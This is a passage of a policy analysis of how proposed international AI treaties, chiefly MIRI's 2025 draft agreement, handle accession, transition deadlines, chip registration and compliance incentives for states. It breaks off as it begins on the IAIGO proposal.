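# Phased accession, transition periods and provisional status in international AI agency designs

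## What joining before complying means

Phased accession lets a state join a treaty or an international organisation before it meets all the rules, on terms that set out how and by when it will meet them. Arms control, trade and environmental treaties have used it for decades. Designers of an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide whether to use it too. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions, and its introduction lists some open design questions, such as whether an informal club would be enough at first and whether members should decide by consensus or simple majority. The list does not include how to treat a willing state that does not yet comply, though an agency with demanding rules would probably face that problem from the start.

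Suppose a state with dozens of large data centres wants to join an AI agency. One of the centres is six months from completing a training run for a frontier model, meaning one at the edge of what AI systems can do, and the agency's rules forbid runs of that size. If the agency insists on compliance first, the state must halt the run and open every data centre to inspection before it gets anything in return. It may well decide to stay outside, where the rules do not apply to the run. If the agency admits the state as it is, it will have a member doing what its rules exist to prevent. Phased terms are an attempt at a middle course, but there is a standing worry that they will become permanent.

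### What binds the state, and from when

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general law. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, so the state in the example owes the agency nothing before it signs anything.

Signature usually comes first. Some treaties give it full binding force, but most large ones require a further step before the main obligations apply. Until then, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The Convention doesn't list such acts, so it is arguable whether this duty covers the training run. Finishing the run looks like a breach if the AI treaty's purpose is to keep any model of that size from existing,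 but probably isn't one if the purpose is to put future training under supervision. Drafters who want the run paused from the day of signature should say so in the text.

Ratification is the act by which a signatory consents to be bound by the treaty, normally by lodging a document with the depositary (the government or official who keeps the treaty's records). Until the treaty enters into force, a state that has ratified it is only a "contracting state", and the Article 18 duty still applies to it unless entry into force is unduly delayed.

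A treaty enters into force on the date or under the condition it sets. If it sets neither, it does so once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. From then on the state is a party and must perform the treaty in good faith. Under Article 27, a party may not use its domestic law to justify failing to perform, so a government is still in breach if its parliament has not yet passed the statute for halting private training runs.

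A state that never signed a treaty can join by accession in the narrow legal sense. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of select depositary terms* gives accession the same legal effect as ratification, and limits it to cases where the treaty provides for it or all the parties agree. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, adds that accession usually comes after the treaty has entered into force. In that case, under Article 24, the treaty binds the new party on the day it consents, unless the treaty provides otherwise. With no signature stage or waiting period, a state that acceded while the forbidden run was still going would be in breach on its first day as a party. Any time it gets to comply has to come from the treaty's text or from a power that the text gives to the agency.

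The state probably could not give itself time through a reservation without permission. A reservation is a unilateral statement that a certain provision will not apply to the state, or will not apply fully. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out reservations incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose. Where a treaty founds an international organisation, as an AI agency treaty would, Article 20 also requires the organisation's competent organ to accept the reservation, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

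Provisional application, by contrast, makes duties start early. Article 25 of the United Nations convention allows states to apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it. Inspectors could then start work in the example state while its legislature is still debating ratification. The weakness is that, unless the states have agreed otherwise, any one of them can end provisional application for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

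Under Article 28, a treaty does not normally apply to acts completed before it entered into force for the state concerned. If the run had finished a week earlier, the rules would not have covered the training itself unless the drafters had shown a different intention. A state that knows the date in advance therefore has a reason to finish training before then.

### Four devices

Four arrangements let a state in, or partly in, before it complies. Drafts often combine them, but each answers a different difficulty.

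Observer status lets a state attend meetings without a vote and without the duties of a member. The argument for it is that strict entry terms tend to keep out the states that matter most, in this case the few with frontier training runs. An observer hears the discussion, learns the inspectors' methods and may join later. Until it joins, the agency has no legal authority over it.

A compliance deadline applies to a state that has already become a party. The state is bound from the start but has a transition period, usually with milestones, in which to meet its obligation, because physical work takes time. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, cite the START agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which spread cuts in strategic nuclear weapons over seven years, in phases of three, two and two. They trace transitional arrangements in modern treaties back to the International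 Monetary Fund's founding agreement of 1945, and argue that a transition period will be necessary whether or not the drafters provide for one. The time allowed varies. The Chemical Weapons Convention set ten-year deadlines for work that took twenty-six years, while the draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) allows 120 days for bringing chips under monitoring.

Under staged monitoring, the agency begins inspecting facilities in a set order, normally the largest or most dangerous first. A new agency might have enough inspectors for only five of a state's forty data centres. The member may obey every rule from its first day, but the agency needs time to reach every site. Until it does, it has to rely on the member's own account of what happens at the sites it has not reached.

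A grace period for existing projects suspends a prohibition for activity already under way, such as a training run. The argument for it is partly fairness to people who invested under the old rules and partly bargaining, because the state with the most to give up is also the one whose membership is most valuable. It is the riskiest device for AI because a state that is late in halting a training run ends up with a model that did not exist when it joined, whereas a state that is late in destroying old chemical shells has no more of them than before.

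All four devices widen membership by weakening duties, at least for a while. Chayes and Chayes describe a common pattern in which a regime starts with light obligations, to accommodate states that lack money or expertise, and tightens them as experience grows. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raise the possibility of the opposite strategy, which is to admit only states that will not have to break the rules very often and set stricter rules for them. They say they do not know whether regimes must choose between breadth and depth. For an AI agency, excluding a state looks like a poor strategy if that state is one of the handful able to train frontier models, but a better one if it has no such capacity and would only slow the others down.

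### When delay pays

The suspicion that early entry invites endless delay can be put exactly. A member does better by delaying for another month as long as

$$g > pF + B$$

where $g$ is what it gains from a month's delay, $p$ is the probability that it suffers a penalty for that month, $F$ is the size of the penalty, and $B$ is the value of the membership benefits that the agency withholds from it during the month. The condition adapts a point from Downs and colleagues, who argue that a punishment must cost the violator at least as much as it could gain from the violation. The harm done to other members does not enter into it. In their view fairness has to "take a back seat to the correct disincentive".

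In a hypothetical case, the finished model is worth 600 million dollars to the state and the run has six months left, so each month of delay is worth 100 million on average. Each month, the agency has a 20 percent chance of establishing the breach and imposing a penalty of 200 million, an expected cost of 40 million. It also withholds benefits worth 20 million a month. The state continues the run because the total expected cost of 60 million a month is less than the 100 million it gains. If better inspection raised the probability to 40 percent, the expected cost would rise to 100 million a month and the state would be indifferent. Withholding benefits worth 60 million a month, with the probability still at 20 percent, would have the same effect.

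The monthly average understates the incentive to delay late in a run, because an unfinished model may be worth little and most of the gain arrives at the end. With one month left, the state weighs 600 million against a single month's cost, which is only 100 million even under the tougher agency. On these assumptions the incentive to delay grows with each month of delay, so a penalty just large enough to stop a run at the start will not stop it near the end.

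Lenient administration can also reduce two of the terms to zero. If the agency extends the deadline, continuing is no longer a breach, so the expected penalty is zero. If a late member also keeps all the privileges of membership, $B$ is zero too, and any gain makes delay worthwhile.

Downs and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a model of two states that start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. A threat of only two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 percent cut, but no threat, even permanent retaliation, can sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and shouldn't be applied to AI. The relevant finding is that the further a rule moves states from what they would have done anyway, the more enforcement it needs. A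 ban on a frontier run would move them far, so it would need a lot of enforcement.

Their best practical example concerns oil tankers. Until 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. Governments then required separate ballast tanks instead, and a tanker without the right certificate risked being detained in port or excluded from it. A day's detention cost the operator about 20,000 dollars, far more than the typical fine, and compliance became almost perfect. In the terms used above, inspectors could see when the tanks were missing (a high $p$), and the sanction took away something the operator needed to do business.

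### Incapacity or advantage

The inequality assumes that a late member chooses to be late. Chayes and Chayes, the leading figures in what their critics call the managerial school, argue that states seldom break treaties on purpose. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to carry out its promise, or the required social and economic changes take time. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, only about half of its members had fully reported their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, as the treaty required. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. In the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), the Secretary-General similarly warns that many countries lack the expertise and resources to take full part in treaties, especially where a treaty requires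 national legislation. Fining such a state takes money from it without helping it produce the missing data. The managerial school's remedies are money, technical assistance, more transparency and better ways of settling disputes.

Downs and colleagues, who favor enforcement, reply that good compliance without punishment proves little, because states choose which treaties to make. They compare this to a school orchestra that still makes few mistakes after its rehearsals are cut. Rehearsals may be useless, or the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. SALT II, the second US–Soviet strategic arms agreement, demanded little, since it allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40 percent. The naval limits of the 1920s demanded a lot, and the cheating that followed was hard to blame on incapacity. The treaty allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000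 tons, and two American ones came out closer to 36,000. In trade, Downs and colleagues attribute violations mainly to governments protecting domestic industries, and many of the offenders were rich countries.

They concede that START and the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, although the Soviet collapse makes both hard to interpret. They also grant that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

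A distinction drawn by Chayes and Chayes helps settle which theory fits the state with the training run. They point out that any government, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur emissions it has to build a system of laws, regulators and measurements that changes what private firms do. Halting one known run in one known building is much more like the test ban, even if a private company owns the building. Finding and declaring every AI chip in the country is more like cutting emissions. So a state that is late with its chip register deserves some patience and an offer of help, while a state that lets a run continue past its deadline deserves very little of either. A state's claim that it is unable to comply is less credible if it then turns down engineers and money.

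Chayes and Chayes also expect stricter standards where parties rely heavily on each other's performance, as in security treaties, but they note that governments tolerate considerable noncompliance even there. The United States kept the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in force through years of argument over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that was widely regarded as a deliberate breach, and the Soviets eventually agreed to remove it. The United States could be patient because the violation did not threaten the treaty's basic bargain, but a forbidden frontier model might threaten the basic bargain of an AI agreement.

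### Questions for every case

Whichever school is right about motives, the outcome of a phased arrangement depends heavily on four details of its terms.

- When does the clock start? If it starts at the treaty's entry into force, a state that joins late has less time left, which is a reason to join early. If it starts at each state's own accession, waiting outside uses up none of the allowance.
- Who may extend the deadline, and how often? A late member that can block the decision, or trade votes with other late members, is partly its own judge.
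- What does a member lose by being late? This covers the size of the penalty and also whether it follows automatically or needs a fresh political decision each time.
- What does a late member keep in the meantime? It may keep its vote, its access to shared technology and the forbidden project itself. In the example the project matters most, since after six months of tolerated delay the state has a finished model, and no later penalty will untrain it.

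## The MIRI draft agreement: 120 days to bring chips under monitoring

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a complete treaty text with deadlines counted in days. MIRI is a research group that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until the risks are under control. The team acknowledges that the political will does not exist yet and describes the numbers in the text as best guesses.

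The main limits apply to the size of a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that the chips perform. The draft bans runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, and smaller runs need no permission. The ban starts somewhat below the frontier at the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train.

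An Executive Council governs the coalition by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council keeps the registers, coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the technical rules. Either Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions.

### Deadlines that run from entry into force

Article V concerns "covered chip clusters", sets of linked or co-located AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Within 120 days after the agreement enters into force, each party must find every such cluster in its territory, register its location and the type and number of its chips, and consolidate the clusters into facilities that inspectors can reach. Large data centres can stay where they are. Owners keep their chips,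 but those with small clusters may have to move them to a larger building and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues expect states to locate large data centres in days or weeks, but they note that consolidating the chips could take longer because the receiving facilities may need new capacity. The draft gives parties the same 120 days for both tasks and makes no provision for a party whose building work overruns.

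After the first register, each party must send an updated one at least every 90 days. But 1,000 H100s could pass the $10^{24}$ limit in under twelve days, well within that interval. The draft therefore also requires a party to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and to get the Technical Body's approval for the move.

Every three years after entry into force, the Executive Council convenes a conference of all parties to review how the agreement is working. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has such conferences every five years. Scher and colleagues chose three because AI changes quickly, and they think even that may be too long. Only the Council, not the conference, can amend the agreement. It does so by consensus, and its amendments bind the other parties whether or not they agree.

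The Council could certainly extend the 120 days by amendment. The Technical Body might also be able to, because Article V lets it change "implementation methods", subject to the Council's veto, and a deadline is arguably one of those. The United States and China decide in either case, and each can refuse an extension to the other. But a formal finding that a party has broken the agreement is also a Council decision and so seems to need the consent of both, which means that each can probably block a finding against itself, while smaller parties cannot.

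*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version of the text that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same periods of 120 days, 90 days and 12 months, but its Executive Council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most questions by majority. A great power that joined late could therefore lose a vote there, which it could not under the November draft.

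The Council can punish a violation by requiring extra monitoring, ordering the party to give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions, but none of these follows automatically on Day 121. Article XII also lets any party act alone on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, including by sabotage and even military strikes as a last resort. The draft presumes this aim when a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, but not when a register is late. The consequences of merely missing the deadline therefore depend on what two governments can agree on at the time, and may be very small.

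### Models that already exist

Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. The draft lets people keep using these legacy models. Many of their developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so no agency could realistically stop their use, but it can restrict large modifications. The draft counts any further training of a model created before entry into force as post-training, and bans post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model.

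This exemption is permanent, since the draft sets no date for retiring the old models. It assumes that running them is fairly safe. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through use alone. They add that if anyone had already trained a model whose use could cause catastrophic harm, governments would also need controls on use, which would be more invasive.

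The exemption covers whatever exists on the day the agreement enters into force, so it gets riskier the longer that takes. A training run still under way on that day gets no grace period.

### The largest clusters first

Appendix D of the draft, on locating chips, has a timetable of its own. States register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on Day 1, those over 1,000 by Day 10, those over 100 by Day 100, and the remaining covered clusters by Year 2. (An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100 chip.)

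It makes sense to start with large clusters because they can reach the training limit fastest and are the easiest to find. A facility with over 10,000 chips usually has its own electrical substation and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Below about 100 chips, governments have to rely more on owners' reports, sales records, whistleblowers and black-market investigations. Because a small number of facilities hold most of the world's AI chips, the first two deadlines would cover the majority of chips, even though most clusters would still be unregistered.

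The dates also follow the $10^{24}$ limit closely. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of various sizes would need to reach it, on the "realistic but optimistic" assumption that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their peak speed. A single H100 would need 11,691 days. A cluster of $N$ chips that stays unregistered for $D$ days could therefore perform

$$\frac{N \times D}{11{,}691}$$

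times the forbidden amount. The table applies this to each band, and its last column shows what would be possible if states used the whole 120 days of Article V instead.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline in Appendix D | Time for the smallest cluster to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Multiple of the limit the largest cluster could reach by its deadline | The same by Day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
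| 10,000 to 100,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | about 8.5 | about 1,030 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days | about 8.5 | about 103 |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days | about 8.5 | about 10 |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 731 days | about 6.2 | about 1 |

A cluster at the bottom of its band just fails to reach the limit in time. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs 11.7 days, and its deadline is Day 10. A cluster at the top of the band has plenty of time. With just under 10,000 chips it also has until Day 10, and by then it could perform about 8.5 times the forbidden amount. (The top band has no upper limit, and the table stops at 100,000 only because Scher and colleagues' own table does.)

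None of this training would be legal, since the ban applies from the first day. The figures are for what a cheat could finish before inspectors knew the cluster existed. A run of $8.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP is about twice the size of the run behind DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had already passed $10^{25}$ FLOP by 2025, so the run would be a serious breach but would not produce a frontier model by size alone. With 16-bit arithmetic, the cheat could do only about half as much computation in the same time.

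Post-training is a bigger gap. Its limit is ten times lower, so every cluster reaches it ten times sooner. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 28 hours, and one of just under 10,000 could perform 85 times the permitted amount by Day 10. The deadlines don't account for this lower limit. Since the most capable models on Day 1 would all be legacy models, a cheat might well prefer to improve one of them rather than train a new one.

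Bands also create an incentive to split clusters. An owner who divided 10,000 chips into clusters of just under 1,000 would move the deadline from about Day 1 to Day 100. This would allow a hundred times as much unregistered computing in total, but a single run could use all of it only if the clusters could work together. Article V forbids parties to disperse or conceal chips for this purpose. Under the plan, officials also go to the major data centres on Day 1 to stop chips from leaving, supported by aerial surveillance.

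### 120 days or two years

The deadlines in Article V and Appendix D conflict. Article V requires each party to have located, registered and consolidated all its covered clusters by Day 120, but Appendix D gives parties until Year 2 to register clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. A government that discovered a 40-chip cluster in a university department in month six would be on schedule under the appendix but already in breach of Article V.

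Appendix D narrows the conflict by also having owners report every covered cluster to their own government from Day 1. By Day 100, governments should have received all these reports and shared them with the international inspectors, which leaves the extra time for finding clusters that owners failed to report. This division of work is sensible, but Article V does not include it. Under the current text, a government that searched honestly and missed a cluster is in the same legal position as one that hid a cluster on purpose. Drafters could fix this by keeping the 120-day deadline for clusters the government knows about and setting a later date for completing the search.

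The notes to Article V give another example schedule, in which states declare and centralise clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those of more than 10,000 in the next 30. This is much slower for the largest clusters than Appendix D. A cluster of just under 100,000 chips could stay unregistered until Day 40 and perform about 340 times the forbidden amount of computation, compared with 8.5 times under Appendix D. Registering the largest clusters first is therefore not much of a safeguard by itself. The deadlines also have to match the speed of the chips, and would have to change as chips or training methods improve.

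Alongside this example, Scher and colleagues warn that staging might give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. They think it could be worth the risk because intelligence services will need time to build up their ability to detect violations, and a rule can't be enforced before then. They cite as a precedent the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Underground testing continued after the treaty, so the precedent is not entirely encouraging.

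How much it would matter if a government hid chips depends on how many are already hidden. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Those chips would be missing from many official sales records on Day 1, so a government that wanted a secret reserve could have one without moving chips from a known site.

### Switched off until verified

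Articles VI to IX set no dated deadlines for parties to comply, but two of them require shutdowns where monitoring or verification is lacking, which may work better. Under Article VI, a factory that makes AI chips must stop production if monitoring is not yet in place, and may restart when the Technical Body is satisfied. Under Article VII, if inspectors can't verify that a set of chips isn't being used for forbidden work, the owner must power the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

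Under these rules, a chip factory loses money every day that its monitoring equipment is not working, so its owner has a strong reason to hurry even without a deadline. Article V has the opposite effect, because a cluster can keep earning money while it waits for registration. The obvious improvement would be to extend the power-off rule to any known cluster still unregistered on its due date, though this would not affect undiscovered clusters.

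The research rules in Articles VIII and IX can't work this way. Each party must ban certain research, such as work that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, and must create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the ban. Research can't be powered off while a parliament debates the bill, so researchers can carry on until the agency exists. This means a government benefits from delay, and the agreement sets no deadline. That looks like an oversight. Setting up an agency takes legislation and money, so it would be reasonable to allow some months, but with a fixed end date.

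The earlier version of the treaty, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also set a deadline for the agency. A party reports a training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP in advance, and the run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes by giving notice. This rule would have been risky for a new agency with more requests than its staff could handle, because failing to send a single notice in time would let a run through. The November draft requires written approval instead, so a run is no longer approved if the agency does not respond.

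### Leaving

A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help the other parties ensure that it cannot train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes sending its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, into the control of bodies that the Executive Council approves, or making them permanently inoperable. After withdrawing, it remains subject to protective actions under Article XII.

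These terms go well beyond precedent, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year's. The worry is that a state could join, use its membership to buy chips and build factories, and then leave with them. For the same reason, the draft allows sales of chip-making equipment between parties only if the Council agrees by consensus, after an assessment of the risk that the buyer will withdraw.

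A rule of this kind depends on a complete register. A state that gives notice in month six leaves in month eighteen, half a year before the last clusters are due for registration under Appendix D, so nobody could be sure that it had handed over everything. A government determined to leave might not hand over anything. Scher and colleagues themselves raise the case of North Korea, which left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters.

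The terms also offer no trial membership to states that are still deciding whether to join. A government that joins and then changes its mind loses all its large AI clusters, including those it had before joining. That should discourage insincere applicants, though it may also discourage cautious ones. A member already in difficulty loses much less by being late than by leaving.

### A state that joins in year three

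The draft has no clause on accession or entry into force, and the closing articles of the earlier treaty, on amendment and withdrawal, have none either. MIRI describes the text as a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, "to be later joined by other nations", so every party except those two would join later, with no accession terms to follow. An agreement with many founding members would leave only a few latecomers in that position.

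Suppose a state with a dozen large data centres and several hundred small clusters wants to join in year three. Without an accession clause, it would first need the consent of every existing party. The first newcomer would have to persuade two governments and the fiftieth would have to persuade fifty-one, any of which could demand something in return. This would conflict with the coalition's aim of including as many countries as possible.

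Article V counts its 120 days from "the Agreement entering into force". On a literal reading, that date was almost three years before the state joined, so the state would be in breach on its first day unless it had already found and registered all its chips. On a more generous reading, the 120 days start when the agreement enters into force for that state, but it is then unclear whether the staged dates in Appendix D also restart. If they don't, a cluster of 100,000 chips could go unregistered for four months, which by the arithmetic above is enough for about a thousand times the forbidden amount of training. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a special rule for states that join after its deadlines have passed, and an AI agreement would need one too.

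The draft's exemption for legacy models is meant to cover those that existed before the agreement entered into force. Suppose the state trained a model with $10^{26}$ FLOP in year two, while it was still outside the agreement. No article clearly requires it to delete the model or stop using it when it joins. If it may keep the model, other states have a reason to train first and join later.

The draft addresses this mainly by penalizing states that stay outside. Only parties may own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision. Requests to sell chips to outsiders are presumptively denied, and outsiders face sanctions and possibly force if they train forbidden models. These measures would make it hard for a state that depends on imported chips to wait three years, but the more dangerous kind of state, one with its own chip industry or a large stock bought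 before the agreement, could wait much longer.

Scher and colleagues present the text as an illustration, and they note that under the NPT each country negotiated the details of its inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An AI agency could do the same with each newcomer's timetable. It would still need a few fixed terms, because a state negotiating alone will ask for as much time as it can get. The treaty could count its deadlines from each state's own accession, apply the Day 1 and Day 10 dates to that state's large clusters, and require the state to declare those clusters before it joins. The last condition is plausible, since Appendix D already assumes that the founding states will have been tracking their clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement begins.

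### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but a treaty led by China could hardly admit it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest a solution modelled on Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. They say Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but has repeatedly declared itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Under their proposal, Taiwan would make a similar declaration about the AI agreement and open its facilities to routine and challenge inspections (inspections at short notice of a suspected site).

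Taiwan would take on a member's duties without becoming a member, the reverse of observer status. The precedent shows that this is possible, but the AI version would need more detail. Read literally, the draft sets a presumption against supplying AI chips and chip-making machines to any entity outside a party state. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, depends on imported machines, so the special agreement would have to lift that presumption. It would also have to settle who approves the sales. If Taiwan came under the rule for parties, each sale of chip-making equipment would need the Council's consensus, which would give China a veto over new machines for Taiwan's most important industry. Taiwan would also need its own start date for the 120 days, which should probably be the first day of the agreement because its factories supply everyone else's chips.

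### Six stages

Appendix C describes a six-stage path by which the world might reach such an agreement. Scher and colleagues call this path a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Both countries begin tracking chips.
2. The two governments set up secure channels, tell each other once a year about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs. Other countries begin to disclose information voluntarily.
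3. The two lead negotiations on the training ban and the chip rules, and test methods of verification.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice and develops superintelligence safely.

The stages phase in the whole regime, while Appendix D phases in each party's duties. The second stage would be the most useful to a state that isn't ready to join, because the state could start reporting its data centres and large models without accepting any limits. It would report in a standard format taken from the one that the United States and China use with each other. By the time the agreement opened to that state, its government would have practised counting chips, the task most likely to delay it.

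The scenario is weak because it has no dates and no test for when one stage is complete and the next begins. Nothing in the first three stages stops a training run, so a government could stay in the second stage for years, reporting each larger run on time, without breaking any commitment. The earlier treaty came with a warning against taking smaller steps first. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that the situation was already out of hand and might not get much clearer before it was too late. Scher and colleagues include the stages because governments can start on them now, but they agree that waiting lets AI hardware spread and makes monitoring harder. On their own account of the danger, the early stages are useful only if they are short.

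## Staged entry in four other AI agency and treaty proposals

The MIRI draft sets dates for its founding parties. Of four other proposals, only a treaty for a global compute cap has articles on entry into force, and it would bind a new party within a month. The other three describe an organisation and leave its terms of entry to later negotiators. The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges would leave binding rules to later agreements. The International AI Governance Organization would spend several years building itself up before enforcing its main rule. The Harnessing AI Risk proposal would suspend American or Chinese membership until both countries had joined.

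### A ban within thirty days

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a paper from the AI company Conjecture, proposes a short treaty that borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each party must prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at $10^{24}$ FLOP, the same figure as in the MIRI draft. For systems between $10^{21}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, developers and users must show that they follow safeguards such as security rules and outside audits.

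The treaty enters into force 60 days after the second ratification. For a state that ratifies or accedes later, it takes effect 30 days after that state deposits its document. The treaty has no transition period and gives nobody the power to grant one. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its members years to destroy the chemical weapons they already had, but Miotti did not borrow that part.

The ban is also wider than MIRI's because it covers possession and use as well as development. The state with the unfinished training run would have to stop the run and outlaw the large models its companies already use. Since the weights of many such models are public, the ban would also apply to private citizens with a copy on their own machines. Read literally, the article only requires the state to prohibit these things, so a law in force on the thirtieth day might satisfy it even if some copies survived.

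A state chooses the day on which it deposits its document, so it can pass the law and halt the run before the thirty days begin. Without that choice, thirty days would be far too short. In practice, the transition takes place before the state joins and has no end date. A government could sign the treaty, announce that it was preparing legislation, and let its companies go on training for years. As a signatory, it would have only the general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Finishing a forbidden run would probably breach that duty, but no agency would exist to rule on it.

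The text also puts little pressure on states that delay joining. Two states with no large data centres could bring it into force between them. Parties may not transfer forbidden AI systems to anyone, but they may keep selling chips to non-parties. The MIRI draft would largely stop such sales.

The treaty sets a date for the prohibition but not for verifying it. Parties must report their large concentrations of chips to "relevant international authorities", with no deadline, and must negotiate in good faith over inspections and a future agency. Until those talks succeed, each party has to trust that the others are complying. The treaty lists no penalties. Parties report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

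A state that complied when it joined could later fall out of compliance. Miotti expects the thresholds to fall as training methods improve, and parties would review them at least once a year. If the limit fell to $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a model trained with $8 \times 10^{23}$ would become illegal to possess, and the draft doesn't say whether its owner would get time to retire it. A short grace period would make more sense here than at entry, because the owner did nothing wrong and could not have known the new limit in advance.

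The draft's definition counts only 32-bit operations towards the cap, but developers do most of the arithmetic in large training runs at lower precision. A literal reading would exclude much of a modern run, which might let a reluctant state avoid the cap altogether.

### Join the convention first, accept the rules later

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposes that states first agree on shared objectives and principles and set up a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the members. Specific duties would come in protocols, separate treaties that states negotiate and sign one at a time. Because the convention itself would require very little, almost any state could comply with it on its first day.

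The paper lists nine possible subjects for protocols, including access to AI tools, the sharing of AI's economic benefits, and military use. It puts a protocol on global public safety first. Parties to that protocol would not allow anyone under their control to develop or use AI that poses an unacceptable risk to the world. They would also enforce common standards and cooperate with inspectors. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers:

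- Systems with negligible global risk need no international rules.
- Systems with manageable risk need a licence that meets common standards.
- Systems with tolerable risk may be developed and run only in a joint international laboratory.
- Systems with unacceptable risk are forbidden until adequate safety measures exist.

Under this design, the state with the unfinished run could join the convention and carry on training. Its compliance would become an issue only when it considered joining the safety protocol, and again with each later protocol. Each protocol would therefore need its own rules on accession, entry into force and transition. Cass-Beggs and colleagues provide no such rules for the convention or the safety protocol, and describe their recommendations as preliminary.

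With separate protocols, negotiators could give states a few days to halt a dangerous training run and two years to set up a licensing office. A state that cannot meet one protocol could still accept another.

The disadvantage is that states can join only the protocols they like. A government might accept the benefit-sharing protocol and decline the safety protocol. The value of withheld benefits in the earlier inequality would then be zero, and any gain from the forbidden run would justify continuing it. Drafters could prevent this by opening the benefit-sharing protocol only to parties to the safety protocol, but the paper does not propose this.

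The tiers also raise a timing problem. If the safety protocol took effect before the joint laboratory existed, nobody could lawfully develop or run a system of tolerable risk, and the third tier would be as strict as the fourth. A company already running such a system would have to shut it down and wait for the laboratory to open. The protocol would need either to take effect after the laboratory opened or to include interim rules on who may run these systems.

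### Phases for the agency

The International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO) has the most detailed timetable of the four proposals. Christoph (2024) proposed it in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. IAIGO would enforce a global moratorium on unauthorised development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above human level in many fields.

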